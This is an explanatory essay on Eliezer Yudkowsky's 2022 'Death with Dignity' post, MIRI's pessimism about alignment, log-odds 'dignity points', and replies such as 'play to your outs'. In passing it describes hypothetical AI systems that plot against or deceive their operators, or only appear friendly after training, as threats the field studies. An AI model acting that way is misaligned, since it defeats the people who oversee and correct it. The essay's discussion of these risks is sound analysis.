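# "Death with Dignity": AI Safety Work as Raising the Odds in a Probably Doomed World

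## The 2022 post and the situation it came from

In AI safety, "death with dignity" is a stance toward work that will probably fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out on 1 April 2022 in a post on LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of his earlier essays. He forecast that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. He advised people who agreed to keep working anyway, and to judge their work by how much it improved humanity's odds, however small those odds stayed. The post drew more than five hundred comments, many from people who shared his worry but disliked how he put it.

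### MIRI, alignment and p(doom)

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's own account, he started it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within about three years he had realized that getting such a system to share human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It is now called alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity want. The institute became MIRI in 2013, spent the next five years largely on mathematical foundations, and in 2017 added a more engineering-heavy line of research. Nate Soares was its executive director when the post appeared and later became its president.

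The 2017 effort went badly. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", and MIRI dates to the same year its leaders' loss of confidence that their own research, or the field's, would bear fruit in time. (MIRI has since put its main effort into warning the public.)

People in the field often state this kind of pessimism as a p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that the term is ambiguous about how much destruction counts as doom. He also cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of worried people put it at 25%. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025), Yudkowsky would rather people stopped trading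 these figures and told each other what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

He has still given a number on occasion. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts him telling the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. He has not softened his view since. In an August 2026 debate, he said aligning superintelligent systems was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

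### "Dignity" in the late-2021 conversations

The phrase was in use at MIRI some months before the post. In the autumn of 2021, MIRI held a series of long chatroom discussions with researchers from other groups, then published the logs, which it deliberately left raw. The introduction to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists among the participants Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Richard Ngo, who was at OpenAI soon afterwards. Most of them were more hopeful than MIRI, and much of the discussion was about how hard alignment is and how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be.

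The background is an earlier chat, from the beginning of September, in which Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. MIRI published it that November. One guest asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were dictator, and his first reply was "I don't know." He saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a "miracle" that contradicted part of his picture of the problem, and that preparing for one "probably looks like 'Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline'".

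The mainline is the course of events that is most likely under a person's own model, which for Yudkowsky meant the one where everybody dies. A "miracle" was his deliberately overblown term for what MIRI's guide to the conversations calls a "positive model violation", a surprise that makes the problem easier than expected. It need not be supernatural or even wildly improbable. No single miracle looked likely enough to him to be worth planning around, so he favoured preparations that would help across many of them, such as the capacity to run large alignment experiments without publishing the results, and a search for exceptional new researchers.

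Another guest asked what dying with more dignity would look like in practice, and got only a few tentative suggestions. Perhaps national security officials could explain to their foreign counterparts that stealing and running the code of a human-level AI is as bad as a full nuclear launch. Perhaps more of the leading labs could stop publishing, or coordinate instead of racing. He was unsure that anyone could do these things in real life, and he thought none of them would save anybody without technical progress on alignment, where he did not know what to try himself. He was pessimistic mainly about the technical side. If a handful of careful projects held back, he expected somebody else to build the fatal system three months or two years later.

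Elsewhere in the logs, Yudkowsky uses "dignity" as a rough grade for how competently people fail. Suppose an AI system in training visibly plots against its operators. If they get scared, stop and try to fix it, he counts that as an unrealistic amount of dignity, even though he expects the fix to fail. If they train the visible plotting away and congratulate themselves, he considers that the ordinary, undignified course. He also ranks three failures in testing. Training a system on tests that should have served as an independent check is bad, keeping the tests separate but carrying on after the system fails them is worse, and never having thought of such tests is the worst.

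### The post of April 2022

Seven months after that first chat, Yudkowsky turned the phrase into advice for everyone. He opened the post by saying that MIRI had not solved alignment and knew it, and that Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time. He expected that Chris Olah's research, which tries to read what is going on inside neural networks, would at best let somebody at DeepMind give a highly speculative warning that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what they were supposed to do about it, nobody would know, and with competitors close behind, the project would continue. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

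With prospects that bad, he wrote, people may struggle to stay motivated, "since doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". So, mainly for its emotional effect, he proposed the goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. For example, if the managers receive a real warning and go ahead anyway for reasonable-sounding reasons, humanity has died with more dignity than if nobody had tried to produce a warning. The name "dignity points" is half-joking, but he defined the unit exactly, in terms of humanity's log odds of survival.

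The rest of the post, well over half of it, consists of six numbered questions from an imaginary reader, often with several rounds of follow-up, and Yudkowsky's answers. He says that dignity does not mean accepting death and giving up the fight, and that people with a clever scheme should not act as though it will work just because everyone dies otherwise. He considers it undignified to run through the streets wailing, and says a breakdown should happen in the bedroom or with a trusted friend. He spends much longer rejecting lies told to keep spirits up, because the reader keeps offering cleverer reasons for them. The fifth question starts with how safe Yudkowsky is to be around while the world ends and leads to whether he should talk like this in public at all. He thinks he should, because an unexpected chance is useful only to people who have stayed honest and kept their grip on the facts.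 In the sixth question, the reader asks whether the whole post is an April Fool's joke.

### Odds, log odds and the logistic success curve

In his answer to the first question, Yudkowsky says he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed closer to 50%, "in the more sloped region of the logistic success curve". He was now trying a little less hard, which makes sense because the same effort raises the probability of survival less when that probability is near zero.

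Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). A 1% chance of survival is odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and in base 2, adding one unit, called a bit, doubles the odds. One more bit turns 1 to 99 into 2 to 99, a probability of about 1.98%. Someone who doubled humanity's odds of survival from there would have earned a full dignity point and raised the probability by less than one percentage point. Starting from 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, one bit gives odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

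The logistic success curve converts log odds into probability. If L is the log odds in bits, then p = 1/(1 + 2^(−L)). Plotted against L, the curve is a stretched S, nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. Yudkowsky placed humanity "underwater in the basement" of this curve, where a great deal of good work produces no visible change in probability. Plotted as log odds, the same progress is a straight line, and each doubling of the odds adds the same amount, one bit.

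He had used the curve before, in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote in 2017. In it, an investor asks a computer security expert called Coral to help a drone company whose chief does not take security seriously. Coral puts the company's odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against. A few tactful tips might improve its chances fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, a gain of about 2.3 bits, but in percentages that takes it "from 0.0% to 0.0%". Coral decides to triage, giving up on what nobody can salvage and spending the effort on a project that starts at 15%, where it might bring the chance up to 30% or 80%. The flat part of the curve was a reason to abandon a project in 2017, but in 2022 it became a reason to keep working and measure progress in a different unit. The obvious difference between the cases is that the investor could look for another drone company.

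### What was a joke

The post's date, title and sixth answer left readers unsure how to take it. The title presented "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. In the sixth answer, Yudkowsky responded to the question of whether it was all an April Fool's joke with "Why, of course!", then called the post a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. He then told his relieved questioner to decide which world to live in by working out what is true. Three years later, Kraus still calls the post only "ostensibly" a joke.

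Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, clarified which parts of the post were jokes in a comment that both of them read and endorsed. He wrote that only the title and the answer to the sixth question were jokes. The answer was a joke because it pretended that the rest of the post was one. The title was a joke because a high p(doom) is a belief and "dignity" is a mental framing device, and neither is a strategy for an organisation. Bensinger said that phrases like "0%" were Yudkowsky's usual loose talk, and that everything else was Yudkowsky's honest view. The reader he was replying to thanked him and said the confusion was unsurprising, since the post joked about which parts were jokes.

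Bensinger also listed several possible readings of the title and marked each one true or false. He accepted only one, that a plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their influence on the organisation's decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low and would keep making decisions accordingly. Even this was not very new. The *Financial Times* had reported Soares in 2014 as giving only a 5% chance that anyone would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose to double digits for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, then fell again as the politics worsened and some of the key people there proved less capable than they had seemed.

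The other readings were false. MIRI was still trying to reduce the risk, and it had not committed to staying pessimistic regardless of the evidence. It would not require present or future staff to think in terms of death with dignity. Its researchers chose their own directions without needing approval from Yudkowsky or Soares, and not everyone on the research team put humanity's chance of success below 5%.

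Bensinger had a few figures for that last point. In May 2021 he had sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The second question was how likely it is that the future will be worth drastically less than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The median across all respondents was 30% (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*).

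These numbers refute the claim about "everyone", since three of the five left roughly a one-in-three chance of avoiding the bad outcome, but they support little else. Seventeen people at MIRI had received the survey, so twelve either did not reply or did not say where they worked, and Bensinger warned that the sample might be biased in either direction. A future that falls drastically short is also a wider category than extinction, and some respondents included futures that were good but could have been far better. The answers were nearly a year old when the post appeared, although Bensinger doubted that views at MIRI had changed much. MIRI has since presented its views as more unified. Its *The Problem* (2024) says the institute's research scientists believe that smarter-than-human AI will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if it comes this decade.

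Some of the trouble came from the phrase itself. Outside AI, "dying with dignity" is associated with hospice care, the refusal of further treatment, and laws such as Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which allows terminally ill adults to obtain lethal medication from a doctor. In all of these cases, the patient has stopped trying to be cured. Readers brought that meaning to the post, and one of the first to reply wrote that the goal felt "tantamount to giving up". Yudkowsky had anticipated this misreading. His imaginary reader first asks whether dignity means accepting certain death and no longer fighting a hopeless battle, and the answer begins, "Don't be ridiculous. How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?"

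## Yudkowsky's case for working toward "dignity"

Someone who wants humanity to survive ought to find and take the action with the best chance of achieving that, even if they think no action has a decent chance. People often do nothing instead. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary that one reader posted, starts from this flaw in human psychology. A person might lie in bed all day, paralysed by depression, or give up alignment research and spend a technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. Neither follows from the bleak forecast, because one plan can still be twice as good as another when both round to 0%, even though it is hard to care about the difference.

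The summary lists three ways out. People could change their psychology so that tiny chances motivate them as much as they should, which would be ideal but, judging by the historical record, is very hard. They could change their beliefs by persuading themselves that something they can do makes survival likely. Or they could change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposes, from "Humanity survives this century" to "My actions increase the log odds that humanity ..." They can do a little better or worse at the new goal, rather than only succeed or fail, so they always have something to aim for.

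Changing either a belief or a goal is risky, because the best plan afterwards may differ from the best plan before. The summary treats the false belief as the more dangerous of the two, since each belief supports others. Researchers who talk themselves into thinking that their project will probably work may also have to misjudge how hard alignment is, how much time is left, and which critics deserve a hearing. A new goal leaves all of those judgements alone. It also points in nearly the same direction as the old one, since anything that reliably raises the log odds of survival raises the probability too. (They can come apart when the plan is a gamble.)

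Yudkowsky considers even a dignified death out of humanity's reach, so he asks only for slightly more dignity than there would otherwise have been. He compares the world with how it would have been without one person's work, so that person can succeed however badly everyone else behaves. He also awards a hundred dignity points to anyone who earns one for humanity. The exchange rate is a joke, but it shifts the emotional reward from an outcome that will probably never come to "something you can actually obtain, even in this situation".

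### Olah, the ignored warning and MIRI

His first example is Chris Olah's research on reading neural networks, a field known as interpretability. He asks the reader to imagine that Olah had never existed. It would then be much more likely that nobody even tried to read the intentions of a system that finished training 48 hours ago and is already connected to the internet. Everyone dies in both worlds, but he thinks the world with Olah in it dies better. From there he describes a series of endings, which run roughly from worst to best:

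1. There is no warning, and nobody tried to produce one.
2. People make a heroic effort to produce a warning and fail, because the new system's data is in a slightly different format and there is no time to adapt the method.
3. The warning reaches the managers, who find reasonable-sounding grounds for going ahead.
4. The warning is stronger, or people understand the danger better, and the more careful companies really do stop. A less careful one then destroys the world.
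5. The developers try an alignment scheme that the last sane observers give a 0.1% chance, where they would have given earlier schemes none.

The third ending earns more dignity than the first because its warning might have worked. A warning that managers override saves nobody. It adds to humanity's log odds only because nobody could be certain beforehand that they would override it, or that the engineers would have no remedy to offer. Yudkowsky's imagery obscures this. He writes of "a better look on our tombstone", and of feeling a little prouder to belong to a species in which somebody at least knew. That is an appeal to honour, and a gesture with no chance of working could satisfy it just as well. His definition of a dignity point excludes such gestures, and his case is stronger if the definition takes precedence wherever it conflicts with the imagery.

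Yudkowsky gives MIRI's failed attempt to solve alignment as an example. He is sad that it failed but not that MIRI tried. When MIRI started, nobody knew that the problem would be too hard. The first people to work on it seriously might have solved it, and he thinks it would be much sadder to face the end still wondering whether they could have. He considers the alternative of having picked easy, irrelevant problems that gave an illusion of progress. He writes that people on a more dignified planet would have identified the real difficulties and assigned them to thousands of brilliant young people, the sort who now go into theoretical physics.

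Because of MIRI's effort, a few people also now understand why training a system to appear friendly does not make it want to be friendly, at least not in a way that lasts once its abilities extend far beyond its training. Yudkowsky expects that nobody will listen to them.

This example is more persuasive because it does not depend on caring what humanity's tombstone says. If a problem might be easy and nobody has checked, checking is very valuable, even if it usually shows that the problem is hard. Some people in the field now use "undignified" this way, for example to describe losing control of an AI system because nobody tested a safeguard that would have taken little effort and might have worked very well. Yudkowsky goes further and calls MIRI's work the only attempt that anyone would ever make on the real problems. Christiano and others were also making attempts, so that claim holds only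 if Yudkowsky is right that their work missed the hard part.

### How work that looks futile could still matter

In the post's opening argument, Yudkowsky admits to a "real subtext". He might be wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes alignment easier, which he calls a positive model violation. If that happens, people's ability to use it will depend on how much dignity they were already on course to die with, and with enough dignity they might not die at all.

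To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that the problem turns out easier than expected, in some way nobody can name today. A field with few trained people and no trust between laboratories would exploit that surprise one time in ten, and a well-prepared field would exploit it four times in ten. Preparation then raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 0.2% to 0.8%, a quadrupling worth about two dignity points. In 98 cases out of 100 the preparation achieves nothing, so on the mainline it looks like wasted effort. Preparation would still quadruple the chance of survival if a helpful surprise were a hundred times less likely.

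Yudkowsky does not want anyone to take much comfort from this. He notes that when engineers are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than flying exactly where they wanted on half the fuel. Helpful surprises are no more common than harmful ones, and people do not become careful and reasonable just because they are frightened. He expects a handful of projects to add a few bits, some unforeseen bad news to make things look worse again, and then everyone to die. The indirect route still gives people a reason to do the work.

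It also favours work that would help under many different surprises, as Yudkowsky had said in 2021. In the comments, Bensinger added that an idea that depends on a miracle should need only one, and that one should be unusually likely. Another commenter gave the example of electing a president who reasons well about such things. That would not align any AI, but it would make a government more likely to act on a warning like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

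Some of the clearest accounts of this strategy are in the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish's reply to the post. One reader described what Yudkowsky wants as safety work that does not backfire if its assumptions turn out false. People can apply this work if enough of it is finished when an unexpected opportunity appears. A plan that depends entirely on a convenient assumption tends to reduce whatever chances remain if the assumption is false, and the damage is worse when different groups rely entirely on different assumptions.

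Another reader argued that if most good outcomes need a miracle near the end, the people in key positions should not be panicking for the first time when it arrives. They can get used to the prospect of death now, while the danger is still easy to ignore. The reader admitted to knowing "basically nothing about psychology" and offered no evidence that early acceptance prevents later panic. The argument is still a reason to prefer Yudkowsky's bleak wording to a more cheerful version of the same strategy.

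The weak point in this argument is that nobody can measure the improvement from one in ten to four in ten. People who do not know what the surprise will be can only guess whether it will require interpretability tools, trained researchers or good relations between laboratories, and they could spend twenty years on the wrong preparations without ever finding out.

### Dignity as a quick test

A third commenter on Ladish's reply thought "dignity" was meant to help people choose between plans that all seem to have no chance. People can't say which of two such plans is less likely to end in extinction, because they expect everyone to die either way, but they may be able to say that one is worth three units of dignity and the other four. The commenter claimed that, at these odds, people's sense of dignity is more sensitive than their sense of the probability of survival, and conceded that anyone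 who rejected this claim would have no reason to adopt the framing.

The commenter compared this to programmers tidying up their code when they cannot find a bug. They do not know which change will fix it, but they can tell tidy code from messy code, and bugs are easier to find in tidy code. Yudkowsky made a similar judgement in the 2021 chats when he ranked failures in safety testing, since he could say which project was the most careless even though he expected all of them to kill everyone.

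Yudkowsky makes a slightly different claim in the post, that dignity gives the same answers as a full calculation of consequences but much faster. This is most plausible for deciding whether to rule something out. Someone tempted by a desperate scheme may be too frightened, or too pleased with it, to calculate well, but can still notice that it is beneath them. Ranking two respectable research projects is harder, and there the commenter's claim requires that a sense of dignity can detect differences that calculation misses.

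Nobody in these discussions tested whether it does, and testing it would be difficult because the true odds are unknown. The word "dignity" also has meanings that would mislead people. The commenter warned that the relevant sense is closer to having acted sanely and cared about the result than to having made no fuss and avoided looking strange. Someone with the second sense in mind might rank a polite, conventional project above an odd one with better prospects. People differ a good deal in what they find embarrassing, so two colleagues who agree that a plan is "undignified" may object to it for different reasons. The test seems most useful for starting a conversation in which each of them says what the plan would leave undone.

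### What the stance forbids

Yudkowsky applies the test when he answers questions from an imaginary reader. He usually says first that something is undignified, and gives the practical reason only when the reader presses for it.

Yudkowsky says people should not give up, but they may grieve. He regrets his planet's death and thinks pretending otherwise would be beneath him. He also accepts that people may slow down when their effort achieves less, as he was doing himself, but he thinks those who fight slightly longer die with slightly more dignity.

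Yudkowsky rules out self-deception, including treating an assumption as true because a plan needs it. In his view, people who do this are planning for an imagined world, while a real miracle could only happen in the actual one. He thinks they have probably also taken money and talent away from people who still plan for the actual world.

Public panic does harm even if it is justified, because onlookers come to associate the belief that AI is dangerous with people who cannot control themselves. If an opportunity appears later, everyone who shares that belief will be less able to use it.

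The reader proposes telling people comforting lies, either to keep them calm so that they die happy, or to keep them calm and out of the way while exaggerating hope so that the right faction attracts more resources. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information, and they can no longer coordinate with others or with each other. If an unexpected hope appeared, somebody would have to bring many people back to the facts very quickly, and those people would have no reason to believe whoever had misled them.

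One commenter thought this overstated, because a person who mostly tells the truth, and is known to, still conveys plenty of information, and people often miss or forgive a lie. Another replied with the example of asking death row prisoners whether they are innocent. If people know that someone will lie when the stakes are high enough, they cannot trust that person in those situations, and for someone who thinks the world is ending, the stakes are always high enough. An occasional white lie may be harmless, but a policy of lying to save the world destroys trust on the one subject where Yudkowsky needs it.

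In his sixth answer, Yudkowsky agrees that the post is an April Fool's joke, which fits badly with this rule. A commenter said this would be a lie if he really thought matters were that desperate, unless he clarified it. Yudkowsky replied that lies are intended to deceive, and that calling himself a teapot would not be a lie if everyone knew he wasn't one. The commenter asked what everyone was supposed to know. Yudkowsky's defence does not cover readers who could not tell whether he meant the post.

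The stance also forbids desperate breaches of ethics. According to a warning that appears with the 60-second summary, an action that is far outside normal behaviour and looks bad to many people probably is bad, and nobody should rush into it thinking it is for the good of humanity.

### Knowing that the goal is a substitute

Yudkowsky says that dignity is a replacement for what he really wants, chosen mainly for its emotional effect. The first commenter to object thought it could not motivate somebody who knows this, and doubted that anyone would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future.

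Working for dignity can probably motivate people even when they know the odds, because it doesn't require them to forget anything. People who motivate themselves with a false hope have to avoid the evidence, and they lose the motivation when they look. Those who work for dignity can believe at the same time that everyone will almost certainly die, that their work improves the odds a little, and that improving the odds is worth doing. If Yudkowsky's forecast is right, all three beliefs are true. Working for dignity changes where they look for satisfaction from day to day.

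He explained in a reply to another commenter that an emotional stance is useful when it correctly turns good long-term play into something a person can chase in the short term. Over the long term, he wrote, people should still play for the actual probability of survival. The commenter had pointed to a similar trick in machine learning. Engineers sometimes reward a game-playing program for clearing levels or collecting key items, although they want it to finish the game. The program could play for a very long time without happening to finish, and the smaller rewards give it something to learn from.

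The same comparison shows how the arrangement can fail, since a program with badly chosen smaller rewards learns to collect items forever. The summary mildly defends the change of goal as "Trying to Try", which it considers less harmful than believing something false. But the phrase comes from an older essay in which Yudkowsky used it as a criticism, because people who set out only to try can satisfy themselves that they have tried and stop there. Aiming for dignity makes the same mistake easy, particularly when he writes that he has "earned a lot of dignity already", as though it were savings. This year's work is just as valuable however much dignity someone earned last year. The substitute goal therefore suits people who will keep checking it against the original one, though they may be the people who needed it least.

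The summary's evidence that the mindset works is an analogy with soldiers who expect to lose a battle and decide to fight to their last breath, without coming to believe that a miracle will save them. This probably describes some soldiers, and it shows that such a goal is neither new nor unique to Yudkowsky. But soldiers in a lost battle usually have comrades beside them and an enemy they can see, and may be buying time for somebody else to escape, whereas an alignment researcher works at a desk on a threat that is still a forecast. The summary recommends that everyone try the mindset for an hour or two, on the expectation that those who find it harmful will drop it.

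## Accepting the bleak odds but keeping the goal of winning

Several of the best-known replies to the post accepted Yudkowsky's forecast, if only for the sake of argument, but rejected his goal. The most upvoted comment came from a LessWrong user called AI_WAIFU, who thought the goal amounted to giving up and would inspire less effort than a wonderful future would. After opening with an obscenity, AI_WAIFU said they could not describe themselves as helping humanity to die with dignity, whatever the odds and whatever the best plan. They wanted "a catgirl volcano lair" instead, and if humanity survived, they did not want to look back and find that they had been aiming for a dignified death. They planned to think carefully about the next move, put on some anime soundtracks and get to work.

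Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had spent years talking to people about the problem, and that nobody knew what experience AI_WAIFU had. Bensinger replied that he had read AI_WAIFU as disputing a claim about psychology rather than p(doom). An expert in AI does not necessarily know which attitude will keep other people working.

Another reply compared AI_WAIFU's attitude to that of someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. Evidence accumulates that time travel is impossible, but the stakes feel too high to give up, so the inventor keeps making plans that only make sense if it is possible, when they could have built flying cars. The warning is fair, but the comparison is imperfect. Flying cars are a different and lesser goal, whereas a slightly better chance of survival is worth having only because it is a chance of achieving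 the original goal. AI_WAIFU needed a way to keep pursuing that goal without planning for an imaginary world, and Jeffrey Ladish thought card players already had one.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* after a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. Rose had pointed out that players of Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game, use the phrase "playing to your outs" for what to do when they are probably going to lose. An out is a draw that would still let the losing player win. Playing to your outs means acting as though that draw is coming, because you lose anyway if it doesn't.

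Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Magic, explains the idea with an example. Players fight with creatures, and a player who runs out of life points loses. Suppose one player is far behind, and only End Hostilities, a card that destroys every creature on the table, could turn the game around. The player can play normally or as though the card is certain to arrive next turn. The second approach means keeping one creature in hand, where the card can't destroy it, and sacrificing another to block an attack and save life points.

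| | The card does not come | The card comes |
|---|---|---|
| Play normally | The player loses | The table is clear, but the player has little life left and will probably still lose |
| Play as though the card is coming | The player loses | The table is clear, and the player has more life and a spare creature, and will probably win |

Preparing for the card doesn't hurt the player's chances, because a player who doesn't draw it loses either way. This is true whether the deck contains four copies of the card or one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the player has a 2% chance of drawing the card, and would then win 20% of the time if they had played normally and 60% if they had prepared. Preparing raises the overall chance of winning from 0.4% to 1.2%.

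The article also describes a famous professional match in which Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew Char, a damage spell, and the obvious play was to kill Ruel's best creature with it, which would have delayed defeat by a few turns. He aimed it at Ruel instead, leaving him three points from losing, and then drew Lightning Helix, which dealt exactly three.

Ladish wants people who work on AI risk to think like a good Magic player, who is "careful and engaged, not resigned". He says such a player does not pretend the odds are better than they are. The player knows that most draws lose, keeps watching for the ones that don't, and stops trying to win only when the game is over. Ladish also keeps the hope that Yudkowsky tells people not to invest in. He enjoys thinking about a glorious future for humanity and says it helps him get up in the morning.

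### Whether it is the same strategy

Ladish says that his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differs. His account of playing to outs mostly supports this. He writes that the world is much more complex than a card game, so nobody can just wait for a particular card. People might spend most of their time looking for outs, by searching for alignment methods that could work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would buy time and slow the race between developers. He told one commenter that he did not currently know of any outs, but was working on things an out might require in the hope that somebody would find one. This is very close to Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a surprise that nobody can name yet.

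Ladish also considers whether he is encouraging people to make convenient assumptions. He distinguishes an assumption that merely makes a plan comfortable from something that has to work for humanity to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it reasonable to pick one and start working on it, even if the others probably won't go right in time.

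The arithmetic supports his view, as it did for preparing for an unlikely surprise. If survival requires both an alignment method and an international agreement, and the two are independent, then doubling the chance that the method is ready doubles the chance of survival, however unlikely the agreement is. A researcher can work on the method without believing anything false about the agreement. Doubling the chance of survival also earns about one dignity point, so here the two approaches recommend the same work.

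The two framings could still lead people to different work. In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), the LessWrong user Ruby compares essays on living with a high p(doom). Ruby finds Ladish's essay mostly fine but worries, without much confidence, that it pushes people to look for the best complete route to success, however unlikely. Justis Mills, a Magic player who reviewed Ruby's draft, said that playing to outs might mean relying on a 10% event followed by an independent 30% chance, which works 3% of the time. Ruby suspects that nobody can make such a robust plan for AI, and that more plans should resemble "we're better off if we have decent interpretability" or "at least we talked to the governments". Someone counting dignity points would keep these plans, but someone looking for a winning line could easily reject them because they don't end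 in a win.

Ruby also doubts that many people can stay motivated by something they consider very unlikely. Those who appear to manage it under Ladish's frame may really be aiming to play to their outs as well as possible, which Ruby calls "dignity points by another name". That seems right, because a player who loses after making every correct decision can still be satisfied with how they played. Yudkowsky was offering this sort of satisfaction.

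The claim that the strategies are identical holds if the reader takes in all of Ladish's qualifications, but those qualifications remove most of what made the card-game analogy distinctive. One commenter said Ladish should drop the analogy if the advice amounts to learning more about the state of the game before playing to any outs.

### Turner's locked vault

The alignment researcher Alex Turner wrote another reply the same month, before he had seen how others reacted to the post. He too supposed that humanity was probably doomed, and he began by arguing against giving up. People who expect to have ten years left may want to take whatever job they like and spend time with their families. Turner said that this would make him feel "like a cornered animal". He also argued that it would waste any miracle that arrived, because the people who could have used it would have stopped working on the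 problem.

He drew on instrumental convergence, the idea from AI theory that very many goals share the same useful early steps, which are to gather resources, build up strength and develop skills. He argued that good plans in a probably doomed world should therefore look a lot like good plans in a hopeful one. He suggested better childcare and healthcare within the community, and large cash prizes for ideas about institutions that might help. For research, he wanted people to list the possible miracles by probability, work out what it would take to use each one, and train researchers accordingly, even if no research direction looked good yet. He would tell newcomers that they each had a low probability of saving the world, and that if they still wanted to help they should master deep learning or ask whether Chris Olah needed help. He thought Yudkowsky had too little advice of this sort to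 give.

Nearly all of this fits Yudkowsky's own argument about being ready for surprises. Turner disagrees with him about motivation, and uses an analogy in which Turner's mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault and he is not a burglar. Somebody advises him to look for dignified plans, which would work if the installers had made a mistake with the door, and not to get his hopes up about opening it. Turner replies that looking for dignified plans is different from looking for plans that get his mother out. He can look for a way to get her out while remembering that he will probably fail, and he thinks this search is also more likely to find the dignified plans.

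Turner supported this with the older essay in which Yudkowsky criticized trying to try. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who only wants to *try* to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket, and anyone who only wants to maximize their chances can decide that their first plan does so. Turner thought this older attitude was healthier, at least for people like him, and said he was not trying to catch Yudkowsky in a contradiction. He added that feelings are not beliefs, so a person can feel strong and put full effort into the problem without believing that the future looks good.

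Ruby answers that the two searches differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. When Ruby's wife had cancer, Ruby did many things so that, if she died, Ruby wouldn't look back and think of something that might have helped. She recovered and was fine five years later. Ruby was unsure whether this approach was closer to Yudkowsky's attitude or to Turner's. The two attitudes may differ very little for somebody who already cares that much about the outcome.

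The vault example also makes Turner's case easier than it should be. A rescuer soon learns that a plan has failed because the door stays shut, but an alignment researcher may never get such a clear result. Taken literally, Turner's instruction to "search only for plans which actually win" would rule out some of his own proposals, such as training researchers before anybody knows what they should work on. That is a partial improvement of the kind that dignity points were meant to reward. His instruction makes more sense as a habit of asking how a piece of work could contribute to survival, and people who have adopted Yudkowsky's goal need that habit too.

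*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* argues for maximizing expected utility (EU), the value of each outcome weighted by its probability, without a substitute goal. The post credits its central idea to Ryan Greenblatt: even if humanity is probably doomed, trying hard to save it is worth about as much, in expectation, as saving a planetary civilization, because the possible future is so large that even a small chance of it is worth a great deal. The post advises readers who get bad news to feel it, then carry on choosing whatever does the most good. This is a simpler account of what a person ought to do than any of the alternatives. But it works best for people who can already be motivated by a small chance of something enormous, and Yudkowsky was writing for people who struggle with that.

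### What a card player knows

Joe Collman objected to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* on the grounds that people in real life, unlike Magic players, don't know their outs. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs a person has thought of may be a small fraction of those that exist. Someone who plays to the known outs will still feel that they are playing to all of them, while unwittingly ruining others. He recommended that anyone adopting the frame first imagine somebody screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" at them until they have fully absorbed it.

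He gave the example of buying time, which some people would see as an out. It is easy to think of bad ways to buy time, and some would look rational if there were no other way to survive. People can rely on that assumption without stating it if they forget to ask whether others might find an approach they have missed.

Another commenter said that outs are very hard to identify in even slightly more complicated games, and that one of them may be that the next few turns go less badly than the player fears. In that case, playing ordinary good moves usually beats playing to a particular out. A small change to the invented figures from the card game reverses the result. Preparing for the card gave a 1.2% chance of winning, against 0.4% for normal play, assuming that normal play never wins without the card. If normal play instead wins 1% of those games because the opponent sometimes blunders, and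 preparing for the card gives up this chance, then normal play wins about 1.4% of the time and is the better choice.

Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but he didn't think it was any harder than finding ways to increase dignity. He expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people had found outs and played to them. Yudkowsky expected that any survivors would be saved by a surprise they had not planned around. This disagreement about how survival would come about affects what people should do now, so the two strategies are not quite identical.

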